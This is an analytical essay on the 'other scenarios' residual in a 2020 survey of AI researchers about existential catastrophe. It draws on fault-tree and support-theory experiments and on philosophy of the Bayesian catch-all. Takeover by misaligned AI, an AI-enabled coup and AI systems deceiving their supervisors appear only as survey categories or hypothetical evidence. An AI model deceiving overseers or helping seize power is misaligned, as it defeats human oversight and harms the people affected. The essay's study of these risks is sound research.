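Natural risks are the clearest case. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% chance of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about 2 in a billion. The record therefore suggests that natural risk, including the risk from dangers no one has discovered, is less than about 1 in 2,000 per century. This is a well-supported probability for the unforeseen, although survival may be weaker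 evidence than it seems, because only survivors can look back on such a record.

Human-made risks have no record of that length, but they do have a history of late discoveries. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, scientists began to discuss the dangers of AI seriously in the 1950s, and genetic engineering arrived in the 1960s. By Ord's figures, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI account for more than 98% of the risk from the sources the table lists by name. If the scientists of 1930 had left 20% for the unforeseen, they would have left far too little. Ord also saw no particular sign that humanity was running out of risks to discover, though he added that someone ought to plot the dates and check.

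This history is weaker evidence than an insurer's claims records, because it shows when people recognized dangers, and none of these dangers has yet caused an existential catastrophe. Dickens considers the possibility that new risks look large only because we know so little about them. An asteroid impact, for example, might seem a very plausible way for humanity to die out until we consider how long humanity has gone without one. If estimates for AI and engineered pandemics will fall in the same way, the scientists of 1930 missed much less than Ord's table implies. Dickens does not find this persuasive, because modern technology has no precedent and the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. But the 98% still depends on the accuracy of Ord's estimates for the named risks.

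Some of the best-known stories about surprises involve possibilities that experts had considered but thought unlikely. *Unknown existential risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls that other nuclear scientists dismissed the idea of getting energy from the atom even after Leo Szilard had thought of the chain reaction. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, and four years later he was in charge of the first nuclear reactor. The physicists' mistake is a reason to distrust low probabilities for listed scenarios, but it has no bearing on how much probability to leave for unlisted ones.

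Nuclear winter is a better example of unawareness. Scientists did not think of it until 1982 and 1983, almost forty years after the first bombs. But people had warned since the early years that nuclear weapons might end humanity, so nuclear winter was a new mechanism for a danger already on the list. A reader of Dickens's essay suggested that this may be the usual pattern, since categories as broad as Ord's leave few risks outside them. Dickens had tried to settle the matter by drawing up a complete classification of existential risks, but gave up after about a dozen categories.

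The historical record makes a residual of zero look unreasonable, but respondents can't use it to choose between 5% and 20%, partly because the answer depends on how broad the listed scenarios are. For AI, it would be more useful to record how often researchers have thought of a catastrophe that fit none of the existing scenarios, and how much probability they then gave it.

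## The view that the residual reflects how the list was drawn

A researcher can believe that unforeseen catastrophes have one probability and still write down another, because the listed options influence how much she leaves for everything else. On the second view of the residual, this influence accounts for most of the 20% in the 2020 survey. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1970s, usually with everyday or medical questions, and have found that it is large. But people who see a short list tend to leave too little for "other", which makes it harder to dismiss a large residual as inflated.

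### Why a car will not start

Engineers use a fault tree to sort the ways a system could fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), tested whether people notice when some branches are missing. The three psychologists also describe the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

College students saw a tree diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 resulting trip delays each branch caused. One group's tree had six named branches plus "all other problems". A second group's tree omitted the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and a third group's omitted the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. Everyone read a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

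Students with the full tree put 7.8% on "all other problems" and 39% on starting, ignition and mischief together. The second group's tree left out those three causes, so they should have put about 47% on "all other problems". They put only about twice as much there as the first group did.

| | Full tree | Pruned tree, if students had allowed for the missing branches | Pruned tree, actual answers (approximate) |
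|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel and other engine problems | 53% | 53% | 85% |
| Starting, ignition and mischief | 39% | Not shown | Not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 47% | 15% |

About four-fifths of the missing 39 points went to the branches still on the page. A second study by Slovic and colleagues replicated this and found that people shown a pruned tree also thought starting failures less likely overall. A survey that shows a short list of AI scenarios before asking about the overall risk might similarly lower both the overall estimate and the share given to unlisted scenarios. Multiplying the two would then understate the risk from unlisted scenarios, because both numbers would be too low.

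Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. This is discouraging for surveys of AI researchers, who have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from in the way that mechanics learn from every car they repair.

The experiment compared students' answers with those of other people who saw the full tree, not with repair records. Perhaps the full tree made students exaggerate ignition trouble, and the pruned tree brought them closer to the truth. The experiment does establish that two groups with the same knowledge of cars gave incompatible answers because they saw different lists.

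### Why people leave too little

Slovic and colleagues attribute the error to availability, the tendency to judge an event likely when examples of it are easy to recall or imagine. A student who reads "ignition system" may remember a damp morning when a car would not start, while "all other problems" brings back no such memory.

There are at least two other possible explanations. People may trust whoever drew the tree to have included every major cause, and so assume that anything missing is minor. Or the categories may be ambiguous, so that people file a missing cause under one of the branches shown. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested both explanations along with availability. The researchers varied how credible the cover story was, and separately watched people come up with causes and sort them into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity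 that the designers could not remove made it worse. Credibility explained none of the error, even though people had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain.

Trust in the designers could have affected the residual in 2020, because the survey listed the scenarios its designers considered most prominent. The results for credibility reduce this concern, but the results for ambiguity increase the concern about overlap between the scenarios. The more readily people stretch a category such as "misuse" to cover a doubtful case, the smaller the residual becomes.

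Experience with the subject reduces the error somewhat. *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (Dubé-Rioux and Russo, 1988) found the same error among managers, but it shrank when the managers generated more causes themselves. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000) found a smaller error among people who knew more, though they still did not fully allow for the missing branches.

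Ofir also found the opposite effect in one case, where people who had to produce more reasons for a failure gave less to "all other problems" than people who had to produce fewer. Producing many reasons was hard, and they seemed to take the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. In two further experiments, the difficulty influenced people who knew relatively little, while people who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. That would explain why generating causes helped experienced managers.

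AI researchers are probably more like the managers when recalling scenarios that colleagues have discussed, but they have no special knowledge to help them imagine scenarios that nobody has discussed. A researcher who tries for ten minutes and thinks of none may conclude that few remain, although failing for ten minutes is poor evidence of that.

### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. "Death from a natural cause" and "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" describe the same event, but people usually judge the second to be more likely. Replacing a general description with a list of specific cases in this way is called unpacking.

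Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person can bring to mind for it. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for the alternative, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

This looks like an ordinary way of calculating a share. The difference lies in what happens when somebody divides A into two cases, A₁ and A₂, that cover it completely:

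s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The first inequality means support usually grows when the description mentions the cases. The second means support can grow further when people judge each case separately. Eva and Brooks (1999), in *Generating Support*, credit the second inequality to later work by Rottenstreich and Tversky.

Suppose a survey offers scenario X, scenario Y and "other", and a respondent's support for them is 30, 30 and 20. If she divides 100% in proportion to support, "other" gets 20/80, or 25%, and X and Y get 37.5% each. The designers then take two scenarios out of "other" and list them by name. Seeing them listed helps her think of more ways they might happen, so her support is now 20 for one, 15 for the other and 10 for what remains in "other". Together these three get 45/105, or 43%, and X and Y fall to 29% each, although she has learned nothing new about either.

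Separate probability judgements tend to add up to more than 100% when a question has more than two possible answers. Under the theory, questions with only two are an exception, and Tversky and Koehler found that judged probabilities for these add up to 100%.

### Doctors and "none of the above"

The closest parallel to a survey's catch-all option comes from medicine. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a patient to 59 junior doctors at Stanford University. She was a 22-year-old actress with 12 hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen, and her last normal period was four weeks earlier.

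Half of the doctors, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list: appendicitis, a kidney infection (pyelonephritis) and pelvic inflammatory disease. All of them knew that the patient had only one condition and that their answers should total 100%.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
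| Ectopic pregnancy (what remains of 100%) | 19% | 15% |
| "None of the above" on the short list, or the same possibilities on the long list | 50% | 69% |

The three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" together received 69% on the long list, but the same possibilities received only 50% on the short list, where "none of the above" covered them all. Doctors already know about appendicitis, so seeing it listed either reminded some of them to consider it for this patient or made it more prominent to those who had already considered it.

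The short list also inflated some diagnoses more than others. Doctors who saw it gave gastroenteritis almost twice as much probability as doctors who saw the longer list, but gave ectopic pregnancy only about 4 percentage points more. If AI surveys work the same way, we can't correct for missing scenarios by reducing the probability of every listed scenario by the same proportion.

The 50% is more directly relevant to the 2020 survey. It was the largest figure on the short list and well above the third that an equal split would give, but it was still 19 points too low by the standard of the longer list. "Other scenarios" also had the highest median in 2020, but that doesn't show that respondents overestimated it.

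Redelmeier and colleagues accept that the doctors may have sensibly taken the mention of a diagnosis as a hint that it was plausible, but they don't think this explains the whole effect. In another of their studies, 52 expert physicians read about a man of 67 who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving it, living between one and ten years, or living longer. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so they had little reason to take the question as a hint. The four averages still added up to 164%, and each was higher than the rate in the medical literature. The effect therefore comes partly from people overestimating whichever outcome they are asked about, so a longer list is not necessarily more accurate than a short one.

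The excess disappeared when there were two outcomes, as support theory predicts. Medical students put the same patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78% on average, and others put his chance of dying there at 21%.

Descriptions also influenced decisions. Among 148 medical students, 20% recommended a brain scan for a patient with fever and headache when the case notes named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 32% did when the notes named four more.

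### The pull toward an equal split

A second effect depends on how many options there are. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's probabilities are biased toward an equal split over the events the question separates. They suggest that people typically start by giving every option the same probability, called an ignorance prior, and then adjust too little for what they know. Dividing the same possibilities differently changes this starting point and therefore the final probabilities, an effect called partition dependence.

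Even a small change of wording can affect how many possibilities people consider and the probability they give. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week tend to think of two possibilities, yes and no, while people asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday tend to think of seven, one for each day. In a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated a job candidate's chances. Their median answer was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested more. The letter gave them real information, so the effect is not limited to people who know nothing about the question.

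Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans. They found a weaker effect in most of the probability questions, including the one about the candidate. They found no consistent support for it in one probability question or in a study where people chose between gambles.

Asking for ranges might not avoid the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports partition dependence even when people give lower and upper probabilities.

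To see what this could do to a residual, it helps to write the pull as an average. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgement as a combination of the person's support for an event and a prior belief about the options. A simple version for a list of n options is

reported probability = (1 − w) × own belief + w × (1/n),

where w is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

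The 2020 survey had six options, so the equal share is 16.7%. If w is one half, the median residual of 20% corresponds to an underlying belief of about 23%, and the mean of 25% to about 33%. On this model, anyone who reported more than the equal share believed in a higher figure than they reported, so the number of options lowered a typical residual. It raised the residuals of people who thought the list nearly complete. Someone who believed that unlisted scenarios deserved 2% would have reported about 9%.

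Some of the 2020 results look like an equal split. The mean for every listed scenario was within two percentage points of 16.7%, the equal share for six options. Respondents' median total for the three scenarios about misaligned AI was 50%, which an equal split would also give. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, and people who are unsure have less reason to move away from an equal split. If the scenario questions used the same fixed answers as the question about overall risk, nobody could have entered 16.7%. The nearest choices would have been 15% and 20%, so a median of 20% might be little more than an equal share rounded up.

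But respondents disagreed widely, which is evidence against a strong pull toward 16.7%. The means were close to that figure partly because averaging hid the disagreement, and the medians of the listed scenarios were all well below it.

Residuals in the other experiments were also far from the equal share. "All other problems" got 8% with the full fault tree, when an equal share was 14%, and about 15% with the pruned tree, when an equal share was 25%. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, when an equal share was 33%. People evidently respond to how much they think is missing, though too weakly.

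The calculation also assumes that respondents saw the list as six separate options. Some may have grouped the three misaligned-AI scenarios together, leaving four options with war, misuse and "other". An equal share would then be 25%, and with the same w, a reported 20% would come from an underlying belief of 15%. The median of 50% for the misaligned-AI scenarios fits six options better than four, since grouping would have pulled it toward 25%, but it doesn't show how any particular respondent saw the list.

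### Naming a danger or choosing it from a list

Polls of the public provide a rougher test. In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A year earlier, the polling company YouGov had asked people to choose up to three causes from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Named without a list (2024) | Chosen from a list (2023) |
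|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Nearly everyone in the first poll named three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two each. Percentages should therefore be higher in the first poll, and they are for climate change, pandemics and cosmic events. But the first poll's figure for AI is only about half of YouGov's. Nuclear war also did better on YouGov's list, but that comparison is less clear because the first poll put people who simply wrote "war" in a separate category.

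Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations for the AI result. People may not think of extinction from AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it listed. Or they may think of it but worry about looking silly, and seeing it on a list makes it seem respectable. AI safety researchers are unlikely to be embarrassed about AI risk itself, though some might hesitate to write down a strange scenario of their own.

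The comparison is imperfect because the polls were taken on different dates, and they counted how many people mentioned each danger, not how likely they thought it was. Still, if YouGov had replaced AI with "something else", probably only some of the 17% would have chosen that option with AI in mind.

The gap can be much wider. In experiments that Schuman and Presser report in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Americans were asked what children most need to learn to prepare them for life. Over 60% chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list, but fewer than 5% volunteered it when there was no list. Nearly everyone who chose it must already have been familiar with the idea. An unlisted answer can therefore be rare because people don't come up with it, even when most of them would endorse it if they saw it.

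### When more detail lowers a probability

Unpacking can also lower a judged probability. Karmarkar and Kupor, in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 390 people online that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a certain infection from fleas. One group saw only this figure, a second also read about seven kinds of flea that could carry the infection, and a third also saw the probability for each kind, such as 8%. The third group judged the infection less likely, even though they also saw the total. Naming the kinds without their probabilities did not have this effect. Karmarkar and Kupor think people combine the small numbers in a way closer to averaging than adding.

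Respondents to an AI survey produce their own probabilities, so the result doesn't apply directly. It might apply to a careful respondent who splits "other" into ten scenarios at 2% each and considers every one negligible.

Karmarkar and Kupor also cite earlier work by Sloman and others, in which unpacking a category into only a few examples lowered its judged probability. The examples can take up people's attention or make the category's other members harder to recall. Respondents might therefore give a lower probability to a catch-all worded as "other scenarios, such as an accident with nanotechnology" than to plain "other scenarios".

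Eva and Brooks dispute the explanation for the effect more than its direction. They propose that a list changes people's impression of how many possibilities there are. A doctor who reads five diagnoses may conclude that the symptoms have many possible causes, without thinking of any others in particular. It would then be rational to give each listed diagnosis a lower probability.

As evidence, they cite a study of medical and automotive students who judged diagnoses in their own fields. The students gave a diagnosis a lower probability when the list also named some of the alternatives, even ones that experts considered implausible. They lowered it further when the alternatives were likely. Likely alternatives should have been the easiest to remember, so forgetfulness alone doesn't explain this pattern well.

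If Eva and Brooks are right, a longer list of AI scenarios might persuade respondents that things can go wrong in many ways, including some that are still unlisted. Their residuals would then shrink by less than the named scenarios gained, or possibly not at all.

### Which way the bias runs in AI surveys

The 2020 survey offered an undescribed "other scenarios" option next to described alternatives. The fault trees and the doctors' short list resemble that format, and in both cases people left too little probability for what was missing. None of the exceptions resembles it closely.

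The hypothetical respondent gave 9 of her 20 leftover points to a slow loss of control. If the survey had listed that scenario and the list had no influence on her, she would simply have moved those 9 points to it. The experiments make it more likely that she would give it extra points once she saw it described. She might give it 15, taking 2 of the additional 6 points from "other" and 4 from the scenarios already listed, so the possibilities that originally had 20 points between them would now have 24. The same list might also include a scenario that she knew from a colleague's talk but had forgotten that day, and so had given no points in her original answer.

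So for scenarios that respondents could describe or would recognize, the 20% is probably lower than what the same people would say with a fuller list. Their expertise may have made the error smaller than the students' error about cars. A fuller list might not bring their answers closer to the true probabilities, though, since a vivid description can also make people overrate a scenario.

The direction is less certain for the unforeseen part, because nobody can draw the full tree that would provide a standard for it. Availability suggests that people will neglect causes they cannot picture. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Kates, who blamed poor flood control on the "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". But a researcher who reserves 6 points because researchers in her field have been surprised before doesn't need to picture any particular cause.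 The equal-split effect could push her answer up or down, depending on how much else she puts under "other".

The second view is right that the residual depends heavily on the list, and that a different list could change it by many percentage points without any change in what people know. This doesn't show that the residual is mostly inflated, or that a long enough list would reduce it to nothing. The first view can still be right that some respondents really do assign some probability to unforeseen catastrophes, but the 20% doesn't measure how much.

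## The view that the unforeseen cannot be given a probability

On the third view of the residual, the 6 points that the hypothetical respondent kept for scenarios she could not describe are not a probability.

Philosophers of science have argued since 1970 about a version of this problem that involves scientific theories instead of catastrophes. A scientist who compares a few theories has to allow for the possibility that all of them are false. The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony named this possibility the catch-all hypothesis.

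### The missing term in Bayes' rule

A Bayesian scientist gives each theory a probability before seeing some piece of evidence, called its prior, and then revises it with Bayes' rule. The revision depends on the theory's likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the theory were true. With two listed theories, H₁ and H₂, and a catch-all called "other", the probability of H₁ after evidence E is

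P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁) P(H₁) / [P(E | H₁) P(H₁) + P(E | H₂) P(H₂) + P(E | other) P(other)].

The scientist can usually work out how probable the evidence is under H₁ and under H₂, because specific predictions follow from each. "Other" means only that H₁ and H₂ are both false, and no specific prediction follows from that. She therefore has no value for P(E | other) in the last product, and it is hard to see where she would get P(other) either.

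Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, discusses an example from the philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn. A hygiene inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests them for salmonella. Each dish has a 20% chance of testing positive if the restaurant breaks the hygiene rules, and a 1% chance if it follows them. All five test positive. The chance of this result is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, if the restaurant breaks the rules, and 1 in 10 billion if it doesn't.

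Suppose the inspector began by reserving 1% for other explanations and splitting the rest equally. Her conclusion then depends almost entirely on the missing term:

| Assumed chance of five positives under "other" | Restaurant breaks the rules | Other explanation | Odds of breaking the rules against following them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 97% | 3.2 million to 1 |
| 0.01% | 99% | Under 1% | 3.2 million to 1 |

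The missing likelihood is sometimes easy to find. Romanovskiy borrows a case from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush in which the only listed hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant, and the evidence is a positive test. "Other" then means that Mary isn't pregnant, and the likelihood is the test's false-positive rate. But no such rate exists for a result in particle physics if the Standard Model, the field's main theory, is false, because "other" then includes theories nobody has written down. Using the average likelihood of the listed theories doesn't help, because a new theory can change the average. Einstein's special relativity did so because it made it certain that light in a vacuum has the same speed for all observers in steady motion, while the earlier theories on average did not.

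A survey respondent has the same difficulty when she wants to revise her answers after a year of new evidence. If tests have shown AI systems deceiving their supervisors, she can estimate how likely that result would be in a world heading for an AI takeover, but not in a world heading for something she has never thought of.

She also needs some basis for her prior. Scientists often judge a new theory's initial plausibility by qualities such as simplicity and scope, but they can't judge these without knowing what the theory says. In 1995 the philosopher Patrick Maher argued that people can still have opinions about theories nobody has formulated. Someone might doubt that the next theory will be simpler than any existing one, or prefer winning a dollar if it is false to winning one if it is true. Romanovskiy replies that a person may have no idea about the seventh new theory from now, and may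 consistently refuse every bet on it. This is also a problem for Karni and Vierø's betting method, which finds a probability only for people willing to rank such bets.

### Comparing only the theories on the list

Shimony proposed giving the catch-all no probability. Each investigation has what he called a "local" universe of discourse, and scientists calculate probabilities only within it. If they give a theory a 60% probability, that figure assumes that one of the theories under investigation is true.

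The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 of the "utter intractability" of the likelihood on the catch-all, and advised scientists to compare the listed theories with one another. When they divide one theory's probability by another's, the denominator cancels, and the missing term goes with it:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(E | H₁) P(H₁) / [P(E | H₂) P(H₂)].

The odds in the last column of the table are therefore the same in both rows. Salmon thought scientists lose little by this, and agreed with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn that they always choose among rival theories and never assess one in isolation.

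But a theory can be much more probable than its rivals and still be very unlikely. The inspector might close the restaurant on odds of 3.2 million to 1 in favour of a breach of the rules, when in fact her test kit is contaminated. A contaminated kit would make every dish test positive, so once she thinks of it, the evidence favours it over a breach by 3,125 to 1.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, has a character named Keltham make a similar argument in the online story *Project Lawful*. Yudkowsky wrote the story, also known as *planecrash*, with a co-author who goes by Lintamande. According to *review planecrash*, it conveys Yudkowsky's worldview more vividly than anything else he has written. Keltham has two minutes to deal with the question before a translation spell runs out, so the passage is more of a sketch than a finished theory.

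Keltham thinks nobody can consider more than a few of the infinitely many possible hypotheses. Perhaps the rest should have nearly all the probability, but knowing this would not help anyone decide what to do. People therefore don't usually estimate the probability of the rest, and instead "steer by the relative odds of those models they actually have".

Keltham adds that people can notice a missing hypothesis by checking whether all the ones they have predict the data worse than they should if true. A hypothesis can pass this test even if the data had a low probability under it. Any particular sequence of 20 tosses of a fair coin has a chance of only about one in a million, so someone who thinks the coin is fair should expect to see a sequence that improbable. Both of the inspector's hypotheses fail the test. She found five positive dishes, but would most likely have found one or none if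 the restaurant was breaking the rules, and five is even more surprising if it was following them. She therefore has good reason to look for a third explanation, and can see this without giving "other" a probability.

When things go badly, Keltham would also search harder for new hypotheses, spread probability more evenly, and be more pessimistic about getting a good outcome. How much someone should adjust depends partly on the probability she gives the catch-all, even if she never writes it down. An afternoon's search might be enough if she thinks her models are probably adequate, while a month's might not be if she thinks all of them are probably wrong.

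The test is also less useful for AI catastrophes than for salmonella. Scenarios on a survey list rarely come with probabilities for events in the next few years, so it is hard to tell when all of them are predicting badly.

### Running down the reserve

Scientists who do give the catch-all a probability need a rule for adjusting their probabilities when somebody proposes a new theory. The obvious rule is to take the new theory's probability out of the catch-all's and leave the others unchanged. Romanovskiy describes two objections that the philosopher John Earman made to this rule in 1992.

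One problem is that the probability reserved for unknown theories shrinks as new ones are proposed. If the catch-all starts with 20% and each new theory takes half of what is left, the first gets 10%, the second 5%, and the tenth about 0.02%. Eventually a new theory starts so low that it has, in Earman's words, "not much of a fighting chance", even though it is no worse than the earlier ones.

Earman also objected that the rule misdescribes scientific revolutions. Special relativity made physicists less confident in the rival theories of Lorentz and Abraham, but under the rule those theories would have kept their old probabilities when Einstein proposed his.

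Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid both problems by leaving the catch-all's prior as an unspecified number between 0 and 1. When someone thinks of a new theory, they give it a prior in retrospect and scale down the older ones to make room. Because the catch-all has no fixed share of probability, new theories can't use it up, and one added late, such as the contaminated kit, can become more probable than all the others. But the inspector can again calculate only ratios.

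Earman's objections support the third view less strongly than Salmon's argument does. They show that a simple rule for changing the catch-all's probability fails, but someone could reject that rule and still assign the catch-all a sound probability today.

### Who can point to a gap

Smithson, who pointed out that we cannot name what we are unaware of, finds a similar problem with mistaken beliefs. I can sensibly say that you think you know something and are wrong, but if I say it about myself, I am claiming to believe something I think is false.

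Neither point rules out a general suspicion, so a respondent can still put 6 points on "something I haven't thought of". But the argument suggests that she is badly placed to judge how much she doesn't know, and Smithson cites psychological evidence for this. People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, and those who know least are also worst at judging what they don't know.

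As a remedy, Smithson recommends spending time with people who know different things, though most of us choose friends who share our beliefs and therefore our blind spots. The 2020 survey polled a small professional community. If its members have all overlooked the same things, averaging 75 answers would not correct the error.

In a reply to a reader, Smithson agrees that unforeseen relationships between familiar things are an important kind of unknown unknown, and gives the example of two medicines that interact when a patient takes both. Similarly, a respondent to an AI risk survey may know every scenario on the list and still not foresee what two of them would do together, and it is unclear whether she should include that possibility under "other".

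### De Canson's defence of the catch-all

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that catch-alls are not defective. The usual argument against them is that nobody knows a catch-all's content, so nobody can tell how it relates to the evidence, and so nobody can give it a probability. De Canson thinks that not knowing the content doesn't mean that nobody can tell how it relates to the evidence.

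Suppose someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. If she knows that the friend who gave it to her loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think it is neither. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories were rejected has reason to expect that the correct theory is one nobody has formulated. Both have evidence about how likely the alternative is, even though they cannot describe it.

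De Canson also doubts that catch-alls are the only hypotheses whose content we don't know. A physicist might tell a layperson that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry, quantum gravity, or something else. The layperson understands none of the three, yet critics of the catch-all object only to "something else". Ordinary possibilities can also be hard to judge. The person with the book may have no idea whether it is more likely to be a novel or poems, yet be fairly confident that it is neither. If we could not assign probabilities to propositions whose relation to the evidence is unclear, we would have none for many of the questions we care about most.

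On this account, "neither a novel nor poems" was already among her possibilities. When she hears of short stories, she divides that possibility into "short stories" and "something else still", much as she might divide "poems" into verse and prose poems. De Canson thinks all awareness growth works this way, with people learning to distinguish possibilities they used to lump together while the total stays the same. Steele and Stefánsson hold that some discoveries enlarge the set of possibilities, but according to de Canson they call the alternative "far more elegant" than their own model.

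Romanovskiy accepts that the history of science can justify a high probability for the catch-all when the theories concern something like the fundamental nature of matter. But in other cases no such record helps. Researchers don't know whether syphilis was native to Europe or came from the Americas, and the failures of old physics don't show how likely it is that both explanations are wrong. Romanovskiy thinks "I have no idea" can be the right answer in these cases.

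He also doubts that people always have a catch-all in mind, and points out that offering someone a bet on it makes them think of it. Listing "other scenarios" on a questionnaire does the same. Some respondents in 2020 may have had no opinion about unlisted catastrophes until they reached that line, and formed the opinion behind their number on the spot.

I think de Canson's examples refute the claim that the unforeseen can never have a probability. They don't show that our respondent's 6 points are well founded, because the person with the book knows her friend's taste, while a respondent has only the record of past surprises, which rules out little more than a residual of zero. The more defensible form of the third view is that no single number is justified.

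### Stating a range

The remaining option is to give a range. Under what philosophers call imprecise probability, a person holds a set of probabilities instead of one and can report the lowest and highest. De Canson thinks this is worth exploring for catch-alls, and finds it curious that several of the critics have defended imprecise probabilities elsewhere for cases of severe uncertainty.

Giving a range is more honest than giving a single number when the evidence is thin, but it doesn't supply the missing likelihood. Suppose the inspector's prior for "other" is between 0.1% and 10%, and she can't say anything about how probable five positives would be if "other" were true. After the tests, her probability for "other" could be anything from 0% to 99.9%. To get a useful range, she would have to put bounds on the likelihood too.

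The ends of a range also need reasons. Someone who can't defend 6% may find it just as hard to defend "2% to 15%" over "1% to 30%". A respondent who holds the third view strictly would have to answer "0% to 100%", which is consistent with her view but doesn't show how much she thinks the list has missed.

### Three ways to ask the question

The dispute matters for surveys because each side would ask for something different. Salmon would ask only how the listed scenarios compare with one another. Someone who accepts imprecise probabilities would add a range for everything else. De Canson's account allows an ordinary point estimate. Here are invented answers from three researchers who have to assume that an AI catastrophe has happened:

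| | Takeover | Misuse | War | Other, best guess | Other, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 5–15% |
| Researcher B | 15% | 10% | 5% | 70% | 50–90% |
| Researcher C | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0–60% |

A survey that asked only for ratios would record 3:2:1 for both A and B and 1:1:1 for C, even though A thinks the list is nearly complete and B thinks it omits most of the danger. Anyone who turned the ratios back into percentages would conclude that A and B both put the chance of takeover at 50%, when B's real figure is 15%. This format is fine for deciding whether to study misuse or war first, but not for deciding how much effort to spend looking for new scenarios.

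Point estimates show the difference between A and B but hide the one between A and C, who would both report 10% for "other" even though only A has a firm opinion. The 2020 survey asked for point estimates, and its one general question about certainty could not have separated A from C.

Ratios with a range for "other" would distinguish all three researchers. They also give ranges for the listed scenarios. Takeover gets half of whatever A leaves for the list, so between 42.5% and 47.5%, and for B it is between 5% and 25%. But they leave out each researcher's best guess. A reader who took the middle of C's range would get 30%, three times C's best guess. Ranges are also awkward to combine. The median lower end is 5% and the median upper end is 60%, but none of the three gave that range.

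Ratios also have a practical weakness. Salmon's formula makes them independent of the catch-all, but the experiments with doctors suggest that the ratios people give depend on which possibilities are listed. Doctors given the short list judged gastroenteritis about 1.6 times as likely as ectopic pregnancy, while those given the longer list judged the two almost equally likely. Leaving out the catch-all would not have removed this effect.

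One range for the whole residual would be too crude for our original respondent, because the philosophical objection doesn't apply to the 14 of her 20 points that she can explain. She could report those 14 as they are and give a range, perhaps 2 to 15 points, only for the scenarios she cannot describe.

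## What should happen to the residual when a new scenario is named

If researchers leave 20% for "other scenarios" and then name one of those scenarios, it seems natural that less should remain under "other". On this reasoning, a field that keeps finding new threat models should report smaller residuals over time, and a residual that stayed at 20% would suggest that researchers had learned little.

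Suppose a researcher is asked to assume that an AI catastrophe has happened. She gives 40% to takeover by AI systems, 24% to misuse, 16% to war and 20% to "other". A colleague then describes a scenario she had not considered, in which a few people at an AI company secretly make its systems loyal to themselves and use them to seize power. She thinks this coup scenario deserves 8%. The effect on her residual depends on which categories she takes the 8 points from.

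| | Takeover | Misuse (without the coup) | War | Coup | Other | Total outside the original three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 24% | 16% | – | 20% | 20% |
| The coup comes out of "other" | 40% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| The coup is a kind of misuse | 40% | 16% | 16% | 8% | 20% | 20% |
| Everything gives way in proportion | 36.8% | 22.1% | 14.7% | 8% | 18.4% | 26.4% |
| The coup shows that the field overlooks things | 33.5% | 20.1% | 13.4% | 8% | 25% | 33% |

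### The new scenario comes out of "other"

The intuition is right if the researcher's 20% already covered causes she had not thought of, including the coup. She then splits the 20% into 8% for the coup and 12% for the remaining unlisted causes, and has no reason to change her other estimates.

The coup is incompatible with every scenario she had described, so this looks like expansion. But in the catch-all model that Steele and Stefánsson describe, it counts as a refinement of "other", and de Canson's account supports the same answer.

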